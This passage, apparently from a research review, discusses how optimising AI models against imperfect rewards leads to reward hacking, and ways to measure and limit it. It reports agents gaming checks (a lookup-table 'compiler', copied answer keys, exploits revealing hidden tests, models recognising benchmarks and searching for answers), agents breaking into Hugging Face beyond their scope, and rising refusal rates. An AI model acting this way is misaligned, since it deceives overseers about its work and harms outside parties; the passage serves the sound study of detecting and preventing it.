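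Results from the comparison models partly address this objection. These models had similar training and the same opportunities to misbehave in the tests, but they could not cheat during training. In the Llama experiment they behaved much better, so the design of the tests cannot explain the whole difference. Deliberately creating a problem is also a reasonable way to study how it arises and to try out remedies, but it cannot show how often the problem arises in ordinary training. The uneven results from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that this depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

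The objection applies less to the spread of creature words and the o3 checkpoints' growing sensitivity to the grader, because OpenAI did not set up either training run to produce the behaviour that researchers later found. The o3 training was meant to improve the models' abilities. Neither case involved anything like a model framing a colleague. The evidence that rewarded habits spread in ordinary training is therefore stronger than the evidence that cheating on tests commonly turns into serious misconduct.

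## Measuring against wider objectives

A rising score shows that optimisation has changed the system, but not necessarily that it has improved it. Checking for improvement requires a *held-out measure*, which is a measure of quality that the optimisation process has no access to and does not select on. For example, a company that trains a flight-booking assistant on thumbs-up ratings could list what the ratings leave out before training starts, and choose a way to measure each item.

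| What the rating leaves out | Held-out measure | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the booking exists | The airline's records | Minutes |
| Whether other abilities have suffered | A fixed set of unrelated requests | Hours |
| Whether the assistant admits failures | Staff read a sample of failed bookings | Days |
| Whether the flight suited the traveller | Changes, cancellations and complaints | Weeks |

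The staff would record the rating and these measures in every round, including one before training, because comparing only the first and last rounds can hide a decline. In the five-answer example that illustrated best-of-n, the true score more than doubled and then lost most of that gain. Someone who measured the score only twice, with no selection and with 64 answers, would report a small improvement and miss that a much larger one had been lost.

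### Side effects and delayed effects

To catch side effects, developers can repeat old checks after each new change. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which a coding agent keeps extending its own program, does this. Most of its checks for a new step also re-test what the program could do after earlier steps, so an agent generally can't pass by breaking its previous work. When a step asks for faster code, the score is

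$$r = c \cdot v.$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the program's outputs are still correct, including those of functions the agent sped up earlier, and $v$ is 1 if the speed-up beats a set threshold. Each is 0 otherwise, so a very fast program with wrong outputs scores 0. This re-testing finds damage only to behaviour that somebody thought to test.

Delayed effects are harder to measure because other things change while the developer waits. In the produce wholesaler that Bansal and colleagues simulated, customers whose deliveries fall 10% short for three weeks eventually cut their orders by two-thirds. A test that stopped after a few days would miss most of this loss. The simulator can replay a quarter from any morning with one decision changed and everything else the same. The researchers replayed cases where two models had written that they should order more stock but had not done so. Placing those orders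 raised the value of the business over the quarter by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

A company can't observe the same user's month with both the old and new versions of a model. The closest substitute is to give the new version to a randomly chosen group, keep other users on the old one, and follow both groups for longer than an ordinary A/B test does. The company would then compare, say, cancellations after six weeks instead of ratings on the day. It may have released several more versions before the results arrive.

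A user's next message gives an earlier hint. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses 125,528 records of senior engineers working with a coding assistant. An LLM judge read each reply as a verdict on the assistant's previous turn. For example, a request to undo the work counts against that turn, while moving on to a new requirement may imply approval. Excluding opening requests, the judge labelled 20.0% of replies negative, 3.5% positive and the rest neutral. It separately recorded whether the engineer's criticism was fair.

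This measures more than a first impression, since an engineer often runs the code before replying. But like a thumbs-up, it misses faults that appear later or that the user cannot recognise.

### New inputs and new evaluators

A held-out measure can use new inputs, a new evaluator or both. Wahi points out that these catch different problems.

| Check | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs, same evaluator | Memorised cases | Shortcuts that the evaluator rewards everywhere |
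| Same inputs, new evaluator | Tricks that work on one evaluator | Failures on requests absent from the set |
| New inputs, new evaluator | Both memorised cases and tricks | Mistakes that the two evaluators share |

Testing on new inputs exposed the overfitting in Wahi's code-rating prompt. A different measure, the share of reported defects that were real, was needed to expose the prompt that filled every explanation with terms the judge scored highly, because the judge would have scored those terms highly on new contracts too.

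An evaluator can be good enough to compare versions of a model but not to grade single answers. *The Verification Horizon* describes two LLM judges that scored web pages built by eight models for 671 tasks. The reported rank correlations imply that one judge put 25 of the 28 possible pairs of models in the same order as people did, and the other 24. But when comparing two individual pages, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties probably explain part of this, since picking a page at random would normally do better. The judge that ranked the models slightly better did worse on individual pages. Such a judge may be useful for comparing averages over hundreds of tasks, but using its verdict on each page as a reward would be much riskier.

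### Tests an agent can see and tests it cannot

Programming allows an unusually clean held-out measure, because a written specification describes what the whole program should do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). Each agent received the specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests it could run while working.

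The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them as real use would. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test asks for all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

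$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Zhao and colleagues carried out roughly 2,000 runs with three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. In each run, an outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code and selected which version to continue from. Most combinations of agent and search method came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points under all three search methods.

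The gap grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points where the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points where it had more than 25,000. According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, but in the main text the figure is 27 and applies to the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it predicts the gap in any single project poorly.

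Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had gaps. The visible tests barely distinguished strong models from weak ones.

In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program discarded the real compiler because it chose between versions by their scores on the visible tests.

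Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings they widened it. An earlier study by the same team, in an appendix to the paper, shows this more clearly. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and the held-out measure was how fast a whole model trained with the new program in place. The share of tasks where the program ran faster in isolation exceeded the share where the model trained faster by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Some of these failures may have been harmless, because speeding up a program that accounts for little of the training time hardly affects the total.

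### Cheating, missing skill and missing tests

Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the reward hacking gap, but when they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had written a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces could not work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An agent that was trying to build the whole system but lacked the skill could produce the same result.

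The researchers tested this by adding combinations of features to the visible tests. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents building it could do the work once the tests required it. The C compiler's gap rose by 25 points, and the gap hardly changed on several other tasks, probably because the combinations were too difficult. The gap therefore reflects both fitting to the visible tests and lack of skill. This may be why SpecBench found smaller gaps in stronger models, while some of the studies Rogero reviews, which look for explicit cheating, found more of it in such models.

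A small gap can also mislead, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. Some runs on the compiler task produced programs that didn't work at all. Developers need to see both scores as well as the difference.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores can appear even when nobody has optimised for the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without using SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures were on faulty programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that gives three values to a function that takes two. Its developers had relied on a large test suite that contained only valid programs. Half of the hidden tests came from that suite, which the compiler already passed, so 83.3% may overstate its quality.

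### Checking that lags behind generation

*The Verification Horizon* argues that for coding agents, checking a solution is now harder than finding one, contrary to a long-held assumption. A good check has to be practical to use at scale, reflect what the user wants, and hold up as the model gets better at exploiting it. Unit tests don't fully reflect what the user wants, and LLM judges don't hold up well enough against exploitation. Experts meet both requirements, but there are too few of them to use at scale.

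The Qwen Team trained two copies of a coding model on software-repair tasks. For one copy, a monitor read the record of each attempt and penalised known shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. The table gives average results over three benchmarks. The first column adds the paper's rates for passes with and without a flagged shortcut.

| Training | All passes | Passes with no flagged shortcut |
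|---|---|---|
| Without monitor | 68.8% | 40.2% |
| With monitor | 61.1% | 60.5% |

The copy trained without the monitor scores almost 8 points higher on ordinary pass rate, but 20 points lower when flagged shortcuts count as failures. The second column is a held-out measure only for that copy. The other copy had learned to avoid whatever the monitor flagged, so any shortcut the monitor missed would count as honest work. For this reason, the researchers kept reading new records and adding patterns to the monitor. They conclude that no fixed check stays effective as a model improves.

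Their experiments support that conclusion better than their appeal to Rice's theorem does. The theorem proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. It does not rule out verifying a particular program.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, also says that verification is often the bottleneck. It separates two requirements. The record a grader reads must match what the agent did, and the evidence the agent used must be sound. Even if the record is accurate, the agent can be rewarded for an outdated fact if the grader checks it against an old copy of a web page.

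Tests also need checking. Some repair tasks the Qwen Team examined referred to private discussions the agent couldn't read, and some tests required output that reproduced a typo. Tasks that no attempt had solved were much more likely to have such faults, so a low score on them is weak evidence about the model's ability.

Measurement can also account for most of the computation in an improvement loop. In one of Wahi's runs, the models that diagnosed failures, wrote an edit and reviewed it used about 15,000 tokens (pieces of text), while evaluation used about 45 million. The evaluation figure includes running the agent on every case as well as checking the results.

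### Canary items

A *canary item* is a test case whose "correct" answer an honest system should not produce. Wahi discovered the idea by accident. In a set of 47 contract reviews, the answer key for one case wrongly listed a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Several runs still scored 47 out of 47, because the agents had found files from earlier evaluations in their workspace and copied the expected answers. Without access to files, the same system passed 68.1% of the cases.

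Wahi now plants such cases on purpose. These canaries can catch a leak that nobody has thought of, because they detect a copied answer however the system got it. A canary works best when a system that isn't copying is very unlikely to give the answer by chance. If the case has only two possible answers, guessing alone will trigger a false alarm half the time.

A pass on a canary should start an investigation, but it is not proof of a shortcut, because an ambiguous question or a faulty grader can also cause a pass. A fail does not rule out shortcuts either, since an agent might copy answers selectively or use a shortcut that does not involve the answer key. For example, a canary might have missed the lookup-table compiler, which got its answers from a real compiler.

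Canaries, which are deliberately wrong labels, also have to stay out of both the main score and the cases used for optimisation. An optimiser that treats a mismatch with a canary as an ordinary failure will try to fix it. Wahi's system did this with a label that was wrong by accident, and deleted correct tax rules from a prompt.

### How a held-out measure wears out

A held-out measure gradually loses its independence if developers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose they compare 20 equally good versions on a test with a standard error of 1 point. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring version will appear about 1.9 points better than it is, on average. With 5 versions the figure is about 1.2, and with 100 it is about 2.5. This happens even if nobody trains on the test or reads its questions. The effect is the same if a developer tests one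 version a week for 20 weeks and keeps the best.

Small tests become unreliable sooner when they are reused to choose between versions of a model. For a system that passes 80% of the time, a standard error of 1 point requires 1,600 questions. With 19 questions, the standard error is about 9 points, and the best of 20 equally good versions would score about 17 points above its true pass rate by chance. The real effect is smaller because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions.

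Wahi's largest held-out set had 19 contracts, so its 10.5-point gain came from two of them. Repeating an unchanged test typically changed the result by at most one case, so the gain is probably real, but the evidence is weak. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and Wahi treats them as a way to detect problems.

Developers can test the winning version on fresh questions, where any advantage it gained by luck should disappear. They also have to test the previous version on these questions, because they may be easier or harder than the old ones. The fresh set starts to become less reliable as soon as its results influence a choice, so developers can use one set for routine decisions and save another for a final check.

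Held-out cases stay reliable as a test for longer when access to them is limited. In Wahi's system, the models that write edits never see these cases, and the program that runs the loop records only the overall pass rate. If that rate is used to choose which versions to keep, the loop still gains some information about the held-out cases.

Limits on access also have to keep the model being tested from seeing hidden tests. Rogero reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found GPT-5.6 Sol hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. When tests are published, a model may be able to look up the solutions. Cursor used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a public software benchmark, and judged that Opus had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts.

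### Deciding in advance when to stop

Measurements help only if they can change a decision. Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering, it had to weigh its testers' unease against good A/B test results, and it had no rule for which should prevail. A rule written beforehand makes it harder to favour whichever measure supports a release.

The rule has to allow for noise. Suppose a company measures quality before and after a change, with independent errors, and reverses the change if measured quality falls by more than some threshold.

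| Standard error of each measurement | Threshold | Harmless changes reversed | Real 2-point falls caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 points | 8% | 50% |
| 1 point | 3 points | 2% | 24% |
| 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 2% | 76% |

With the smaller test, the company can avoid false alarms only by missing most real falls. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, but it lets the company catch three times as many real falls at the same rate of false alarms.

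A company might match its response to the result, blocking a release immediately if the assistant reports a booking that does not exist, reversing a change when quality clearly falls, and pausing to read the outputs when ratings rise for three rounds but nothing else improves. Wahi's system raises a warning when the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones. With eight held-out cases, the smallest possible rise is 12.5 percentage points, so the system will also raise this warning after many real but modest improvements.

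In about fifty rounds of prompt editing, Wahi's automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. An LLM reviewer had read and approved six of these, but they lowered the pass rate when the system tried them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading a change therefore could not replace measuring its effect. The system could undo the damage because it had kept the previous prompt. Developers can restore a model's earlier weights in the same way, but they cannot withdraw advice that users have already followed.

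### Objections to wider measurement

Some of what people value has no good measure. *The Verification Horizon* notes that people often can't state everything they want from a program until they see one that gets it wrong. The well-being of a community is even harder to specify. A long list of measures may even make things worse if a team starts to treat whatever is missing from it as unimportant. The team can list the unmeasured qualities too, read samples of outputs with them in mind and optimise less aggressively where they matter most. An incomplete set of measures can still reveal harm, though it can't establish that none has occurred. SpecBench's hidden tests, for example, exposed the lookup-table compiler although they cover only part of what a compiler should do.

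Wider measures can also conflict. If the booking assistant becomes more honest about failures, its ratings may fall. Averaging the two only produces another single score with its own omissions. For some qualities a minimum standard works better, as in *Multi-step SWE*, where no gain in speed makes up for wrong outputs. In other conflicts, somebody has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another. More measures also produce more false alarms. If each of ten independent measures has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 18%.

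The most serious objection is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Rogero describes how Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then searched online for the answers. It succeeded twice and failed in sixteen other attempts. Those attempts left a visible record, but a model that simply behaved better than usual during a test would leave much less evidence. A reward-seeking model might do this if it expected to be graded only in tests. Fresh questions and new evaluators would not help if the model could still tell that it was being tested.

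Measuring ordinary use avoids this problem when a reliable record exists. The airline's records cover every real booking, so behaving well only in tests would not improve the assistant's results. Most qualities leave no such record. For these, staff can compare samples of real conversations with the test results, but the two may differ simply because users' requests differ from those in the tests.

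## Building wider objectives into the optimisation

Held-out measures can show that a model is getting worse, but they do not change what training rewards. If a booking assistant's ratings rise while its honesty falls, the developers can add a measure of honesty to the reward, although any measure they add is then no longer held out. They can also limit how far training optimises for the ratings, or give the assistant a narrower job.

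### Adding scores together

The simplest way to widen a reward is to add up several scores, each multiplied by a fixed weight:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k.$$

The weights fix how much of a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. If accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and friendliness 0.4, three extra points of friendliness make up for two lost points of accuracy, however low accuracy already is. An optimiser can therefore keep lowering accuracy as long as it gains more than 1.5 points of friendliness for each point of accuracy lost.

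In the earlier friendliness illustration, accuracy $a$ and friendliness $f$ had to add up to 10, and the goal, $\sqrt{af}$, was highest when both were 5. Suppose the developers now reward a weighted sum of the two. If one quality has even slightly more weight, the highest-scoring policy puts all 10 points into it and none into the other, which reduces the goal to zero. With equal weights, every mixture gets the same score, so the reward doesn't steer training towards the best one.

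This result is extreme because the trade-off is a straight line. Under a curved constraint, like the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, suitable weights lead to the best balance if someone can find them.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes further problems with adding weighted scores together. Developers usually choose the weights by trying several combinations, and the best combination depends on how long training lasts. Adding the scores hides which of them caused a change in the total. The scores may also conflict, as when a safety model rewards refusing a request and a helpfulness model rewards answering it.

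### Holding each score at a useful level

Moskovitz and colleagues assume that each score tracks quality only up to a certain level, which they call its *proxy point*. They train the policy to bring each score to its proxy point and keep it there, rather than raise every score as far as possible.

Their method starts from a standard constrained problem. Let $v_i(\pi)$ be the average score that reward model $i$ gives to policy $\pi$, and let $\theta_i$ be the threshold for that score. The policy should maximise some main value $v_0$ while meeting every threshold:

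$$\max_{\pi}\ v_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(\pi) \ge \theta_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

To solve this, they give each threshold an adjustable weight $\mu_i$, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \ge 0}\ \ v_0(\pi) + \sum_i \mu_i \left(v_i(\pi) - \theta_i\right).$$

Training updates the policy and the multipliers together. While a score is below its threshold, its multiplier rises, so the policy gains more from improving that score. Once the score passes the threshold, the multiplier falls.

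In the version that worked best, each score has to equal its threshold exactly. A score's multiplier can then become negative, which pushes the score back down if it exceeds its threshold. The main value $v_0$ is the negative of the KL divergence, so the policy moves only as far from its starting point as meeting the thresholds requires.

In the friendliness illustration, developers could get the best possible result by maximising friendliness while requiring an accuracy of at least 5. If they set the requirement too low, at 3, friendliness rises to 7 and the goal drops only from 5 to about 4.6. This moderate error in the threshold does less damage than the slightly wrong weight, which ruined the outcome.

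Moskovitz and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, which they trained to write the next line of everyday conversations. They scored each line in two ways. METEOR measured how closely its wording matched a line written by a person, and the other score measured whether the two lines had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They averaged several other automatic measures of text quality and diversity to use in place of human judgement.

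Models were first trained on each score separately, and in both cases the quality measure rose and then fell. On a surface fitted to all these results, the best pair of values differed from the two separate peaks because the scores are correlated. Thresholds from this joint estimate worked better than those from the separate peaks.

Two constrained versions then outperformed training with fixed weights, even though the researchers had chosen those weights using ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the thresholds. The version with exact targets did slightly better than the version with minimums, which let one score go past its proxy point. The exact-target version also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10% too high brought over-optimisation back. A version that maximised the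 weighted sum under upper limits did worse, apparently because its training was unstable.

The experiment used an old model and only two scores. The same quality measure was used to set the thresholds and to judge the results, so it was not held out. The fixed-weight method had the same advantage, so the comparison was fair, but it does not show that people would have preferred the constrained model's conversations. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs at least some access to the true goal, for example through occasional human ratings.

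The method also has a mathematical weakness, because its guarantee applies to averages over the whole of training, not to the final policy. The friendliness illustration shows this if the required accuracy is 5, $f$ rises at the rate $1 - \mu$, and $\mu$ rises at the rate $f - 5$. Starting from $f = 5$ and $\mu = 0$, friendliness swings between 4 and 6 indefinitely. It averages 5, but the developers might save the model at either extreme.

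Later papers work on this part of the method. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried the method with a reward model based on a language model. The function that bounded the multipliers made them respond too slowly after a score had reached its target, so the researchers replaced it with a simple cut-off. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) seeks a guarantee for the final policy instead of the average.

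The best-known constrained method for chat models, Safe RLHF, maximises helpfulness under a safety constraint. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls it more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF, because it needs two reward models and has to adjust the multiplier while the policy is changing. Such a constraint stops training from trading measured safety for helpfulness, but training can still over-optimise the helpfulness score. Preventing that would require an upper limit on the score or an exact target for it.

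### Several reward models for one quality

A constraint does not correct a score that misjudges the answers. One way to catch such errors is to train an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that all score the same quality, and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining them:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_k).$$

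The first takes the average, the second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty when the models' scores differ. In the invented example below, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and one of five models gives a bad answer far too high a score.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bad | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

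The mean prefers the bad answer because one large error outweighs four sensible scores. The other two rules prefer the good answer.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules in much the same way as Gao's team, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained the five smaller reward models in each ensemble on the same comparisons but with different random seeds. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human raters disagree with one another about that often.

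With best-of-$n$ selection from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the mean still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels, but the two more cautious rules did not.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules for combining an ensemble's scores reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, and its performance suffered. Ensembles helped at every reward model size tested, so their benefit adds to that of using a larger reward model. Their main drawbacks are the extra computation needed to run several models and the risk that using the lowest score will penalise a good answer because one model scored it too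 low.

### Errors that every judge shares

Taking the lowest score works only if at least one model does not overrate the answer. To see what happens when they all do, let $V$ be an answer's true value, $S$ an error that every model makes and $Z_i$ an error that only model $i$ makes:

$$R_i = V + S + Z_i.$$

Averaging the scores of many models removes most of their individual errors but leaves the shared error $S$ unchanged. Taking the lowest score gives $V + S + \min_i Z_i$, which still contains all of $S$. Penalising disagreement doesn't correct $S$ either, because a shared error doesn't make the models disagree.

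If the parts of a model's score are independent and normal with equal variance, as in the earlier example of shared errors, only 33% of the gain in a single model's score is real. Averaging the scores of five models raises this to 45%, but no number of models can raise it above 50%.

The members of each ensemble in this experiment were likely to share errors because they started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately, but that even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because their members made similar mistakes.

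The same limit applies to a panel of LLM judges that vote. Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, the majority accepts only 2.8%. But if 5% of bad answers fool all three judges and their other mistakes are independent, the majority accepts about 5.8%. Adding more judges brings the rate closer to 5% but never below it. Optimising against the panel could raise the rate, since training would favour the answers that fool every judge.

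Judge models from different developers probably share fewer mistakes than copies of one model, but they were trained on much of the same text. A developer therefore still needs to compare the panel's verdicts with other kinds of evidence, such as a booking record.

### Stopping early and retraining the judge

Developers can also leave the reward as it is and optimise it less. In early stopping, they collect fresh human ratings during training and stop when the ratings begin to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues call this simple but expensive. If quality declines from the start, early stopping can only show that the developers should not have used the reward.

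Early stopping works badly with combined rewards. Suppose the friendliness score stops tracking quality after 1,000 training steps and the accuracy score after 3,000. Stopping at 1,000 gives up useful gains in accuracy, while stopping at 3,000 over-optimises friendliness. Constraints avoid this by controlling each score separately.

Early stopping matters a great deal for direct alignment, because performance in the experiments by Rafailov's team often peaked early in training. It matters less for methods whose performance levels off instead of falling, as it could in the 2026 measurements by Aouad's team, because training them too long wastes computing power but does little harm.

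Retraining the reward model goes further, because it corrects the score itself. Developers ask people to compare the policy's latest answers, add these comparisons to the training data, refit the reward model and resume optimisation. In the earlier five-answer example, the proxy overrated two answers, so best-of-64 had an average true score of only 0.35. If people corrected the proxy's scores, best-of-64 would return the best answer more than 99.9% of the time, and the average would be 0.90.

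However, a policy that training had pushed as far as best-of-1,000 would give the worse of those overrated answers almost every time. People would then mostly compare that answer with itself, and the reward model would learn almost nothing about the good answers that training had made rare. It is safer to collect comparisons before the policy becomes this narrow, and to restart training from an earlier version of the policy after correcting the reward model.

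A retrained reward model can also have new errors. Wahi distinguishes optimisation against a fixed evaluator from co-adaptation, in which developers repair the evaluator and the policy then adapts to the repair. In a 2026 example, the Qwen Team had to keep adding patterns to its monitor for coding shortcuts, mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues warn that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

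### Rubrics for particular situations

A *rubric reward* divides a judgement into separate criteria and scores an answer by how well it meets them. The criteria can differ from one prompt to the next, so developers do not have to use one general question to describe good behaviour for every prompt.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used rubrics of this kind in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog with an accompanying paper. In one example conversation, a warehouse director wants brighter status lights on a fleet of 620 robots before important visitors arrive in 50 minutes, and changing the lights means updating the robots' software. Under the rubric, the model should prefer the least risky workable plan, limit any update to a few charging robots, say when to abort and undo it, and state the remaining risk. A judge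 that scored only helpfulness might give a higher score to a confident plan to update the whole fleet.

For comparison, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same kind of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten outside evaluations, while the model they trained with the specific rubrics improved significantly on seven. This suggests that the gains came from what the reward measured, not from the conversations.

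Wang and colleagues list rubric graders among the evaluators that a model can learn to exploit. If the four criteria carry equal weight, for example, a stock sentence about remaining risk earns a quarter of the score even when the plan is dangerous. Criteria specific to the situation are harder to satisfy with a stock phrase, but somebody has to write and check them for every situation.

### Training on beneficial traits

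OpenAI's researchers used these rubrics to test whether good behaviour can spread as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, is meant to stop a bad habit from spreading.

They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, planning for what might go wrong and fairness. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 areas, such as health, law, education and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data for one model, and the other 95% was OpenAI's usual mixture. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same computing power, but trained only on the usual mixture.

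On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trained model scored 0.61 on average, while the comparison model scored 0.41. The more important results come from evaluations of deception, reward hacking, safety, health and mental health that the researchers had not built for this purpose. They also trained a model using only health conversations for the 5% portion of its training data, and tested it on other subjects.

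| Extra training data | Outside evaluations | Improved | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits in all 12 areas | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 |
| Health conversations only | 19 | 17 | 14 | 1 |

The average gains were 9.1 and 11.3 percentage points. The health-only model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although its extra training had nothing to do with code. Training without health or science conversations also improved results on health evaluations. According to the blog post, the researchers were initially surprised that the gains spread from health to other subjects.

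A prompt telling the models to give poor medical guidance also had less effect on the model trained in all 12 areas. It cut that model's average score on five health and mental health evaluations from 0.46 to 0.34, and the comparison model's from 0.40 to 0.14. A prompt asking for careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the trained model had not become unresponsive to instructions in general.

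A second test of resistance is harder to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far the effect spread. A general misalignment score, on which higher is better, dropped by 0.36 for the comparison model and by only 0.08 for the one with trait training. But the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that reinforcement learning of any kind might have made the earlier behaviour harder to change.

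### Refusals, real conversations and chance

Part of the improvement came from caution. Across the alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat and from 7% to 40% on an evaluation of emotional reliance.

To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that neither model had refused. The trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.11 across all 20. The average gain was 0.20 on the seven evaluations that measured traits it had been trained on, and 0.06 on the other 13. On three of the four tests of deception or scheming, the change was close to zero (−0.003, 0.002 and 0.011).

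More frequent refusals may therefore account for much of the improvement on those three tests. The gains still have some value, because refusing can be the right response when a task invites a model to deceive someone, but refusing a task is different from learning to do it honestly. The 0.22 rise in the model's score on impossible coding tasks is stronger evidence of better behaviour, because neither model refused those tasks.

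The researchers also considered whether the trained model had only become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used privacy-protected data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trained model did better on 14 of these, so artificial-looking prompts are unlikely to explain the whole effect. The average gain on the 16 was 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, or some of the larger gains may depend on features of the tests.

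The published error bars measure how much results vary between samples, but not how much they would vary if OpenAI trained both models again. Some differences are hard to explain without knowing this. The trained model scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and the comparison model scored 23.4%, even though the comparison model had more of the usual training data. Trait training may improve coding in some general way, or the two runs may have differed partly by luck.

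Only OpenAI has reported this result, and many of the evaluations are internal. The trained model still had plenty of room to improve, since its score for openness to correction rose from 0.26 to only 0.47.

A single score probably could not check such a wide objective. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found that models that did well on one were only slightly more likely to do well on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.11. They also say that their 15 traits are a starting point and that choosing the values of advanced AI requires wider public debate. A company that trains a model for fairness has to decide what counts as fair before it can write the rubric.

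### Acemoglu's case for narrower tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, proposes the opposite approach. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he argues that AI companies are creating "distorted intelligence" by training models to score higher on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmarks. He compares the result to a car with a powerful engine but faulty steering and brakes.

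Acemoglu's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but justified continuing because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Acemoglu takes this as a sign that training had focused too narrowly on rewarding task completion.

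He suspects the damage builds up because companies keep adjusting the weights of one general model for coding, law, mathematics and other tasks. Each round may add an ability while distorting behaviour elsewhere. He admits nobody can know this for sure, because the models are complex and opaque.

The full essay, also published in The Korea Times as *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, proposes that companies simplify their metrics, so that models cannot game them as easily, and build applications for clearly defined domains, with metrics that fit each one. It argues that a model optimised and used only for legal work should not cause wider problems by pursuing legal metrics.

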